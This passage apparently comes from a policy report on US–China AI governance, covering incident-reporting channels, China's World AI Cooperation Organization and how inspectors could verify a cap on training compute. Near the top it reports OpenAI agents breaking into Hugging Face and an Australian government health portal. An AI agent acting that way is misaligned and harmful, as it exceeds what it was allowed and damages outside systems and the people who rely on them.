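| Which incidents count? | An AI agent breaks into websites in either country (Triolo), or an incident causes serious physical or economic harm (Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution) |
| Who runs the channel? | Technical staff at existing safety institutes or new regulators, with national leaders for nuclear systems |
| How do the governments find out? | National rules that require large AI companies to report serious incidents |
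| What do they tell each other? | Undecided, but each side must trust the other to protect sensitive information |

The choice of threshold would have mattered in 2026. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, an American company, would meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government health portal, which would not meet Triolo's test because the portal was in neither China nor the United States.

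Deciding what to say in a message is just as difficult. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers. China would want evidence that it was an accident, and the best evidence would be the agent's logs. But China could also use those logs to learn how the attack worked.

Participants at a conference session in Shanghai cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to stop encounters between their navies from escalating. An AI version could start with a common list of incident types, a standard report and agreed thresholds. But a communication channel is useful only if both sides answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

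### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building a wider institution, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Its reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries.

Graylin describes two readings of the organisation's purpose. On the competitive reading, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the United Nations agrees anything binding. On the complementary reading, the organisation supports the UN's work, because its plans for training, computing and data closely resemble a fund that the UN secretary-general has proposed. Graylin thinks the competitive reading correctly describes China's motives, and the complementary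 reading the actual programme. He recommends that outsiders seek observer status rather than boycott the organisation.

Neither reading makes the organisation a body for controlling frontier training. The organisation could even make control harder by helping members such as Indonesia or Brazil build large data centres, since any agreement on training would then have to cover more countries.

### How could inspectors check a limit on training?

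Several people Graylin met in Shanghai supported an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Checking a limit on training would be more intrusive. Suppose the two governments banned training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. Inspectors could proceed as follows:

1. They work out which sites are large enough. At 40% utilisation, a run of this size takes about 694 million hours on H100 chips, or 107,000 chips for nine months. Training with 8-bit numbers could reduce that to about 67,000 chips.
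2. They build an inventory. Chipmakers report what they have sold, owners report where the chips are, and inspectors check serial numbers.
3. They compare the inventory with power use. With H100s, the site would draw about 130 megawatts before cooling, enough to show up in grid records and satellite images of cooling equipment.
4. They examine what the chips did. The operator accounts for its chip-hours, and inspectors check a sample of the jobs.
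5. They investigate gaps through short-notice visits, with penalties agreed in advance.

The inventory doesn't require checking every chip. If a share *f* of the declared chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the declared chips are missing, checking a random sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of noticing. The initial count would also be easier because a few American hyperscalers own most of the leading AI chips. But sampling can't reveal undeclared chips. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for six training runs of the banned size if one developer could gather them.

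Power use shows whether machines are running, but not whether they are training a model or answering users' questions. It also reveals less when chips are better, because the same training run needs less power. The computing equipment at Huawei's Horinger campus needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so a site with Chinese chips would need 225 megawatts for the banned run. A site with Nvidia's latest chips would need about 90 megawatts.

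Inspectors therefore need records of how the chips were used, though not complete ones. A site with 300,000 H100s can provide 1.94 billion chip-hours over nine months. If the operator can document 1.25 billion of them, or 64%, the rest are too few for the banned run at 40% utilisation.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such records in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the snapshots matched. They could do this on the developer's premises so that the model never left the building. The method depends on chips that a determined government can't tamper with, which is hard to ensure when that government controls the site.

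#### Ways around the limit

The most immediate gap is the computing power that China rents abroad. An agreement that covered only sites in China and the United States would miss more than a fifth of the computing power available to China, according to the Institute for Progress's figures, so countries such as Malaysia would also have to admit inspectors.

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continues, in two years a developer could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP model with an eighth of the compute, or about 13,000 H100s for nine months. Distillation could reduce the compute needed further. The governments would have to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would bring more sites under inspection.

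A developer could also split a run between small sites. If inspectors visited only data centres with more than 10,000 chips, 11 sites just below that size could together hold the 107,000 needed. Slow connections make this inefficient today, but the Chinese tests of long-distance training suggest distance may become less of an obstacle. Inspectors could look for unusually fast links between sites, which aren't normally needed to serve customers.

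The number of developers also matters. Jernite and colleagues count 15 Chinese organisations and 4 American ones that have published original models with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. Most of these models probably used far less training compute than a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow, but if the limit were lowered over time, it would eventually constrain models of this size.

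### Which funding arrangements make inspection easier?

Inspection is easier when someone other than the developer has a reason to keep accurate records.

| Arrangement | Useful record | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Renting from a domestic cloud company | Bills for chip-hours | Bills don't show what the chips did |
| Loans backed by chips | Lenders' lists of the chips | Covers only chips used as security |
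| Stock-market listing | Audited spending on computing | Gives totals, not individual runs |
| State-owned data centre | Government monitoring data | The inspected government controls the data |
| Developer that owns its site and has few outside investors | Mostly its own records | Few outsiders can confirm them |
| Smuggled chips or hidden foreign rentals | Little that is reliable | The parties want to avoid detection |

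Oracle's contract with OpenAI is fairly easy to check because the landlord, the lenders and the developer each keep their own accounts. They would have to cooperate to hide a large training run. When one company owns the chips and trains the model, inspectors have fewer records to compare.

Public money can help or hinder oversight of AI computing. China's national platform already monitors most of the country's AI computing, which could give Beijing a better overview than Washington has. Foreign inspectors would still need independent evidence, because a government that wanted to cheat could alter its own data or order state companies to keep quiet.

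Both governments could improve the records without a treaty by attaching conditions to the help they already give. The United States could require owners to register their chips before claiming the tax write-off for servers, and Chinese cities could ask the same of data centres that accept vouchers. The American export rule of November 2026 already puts pressure on foreign sites to track how much computing they rent to Chinese companies.
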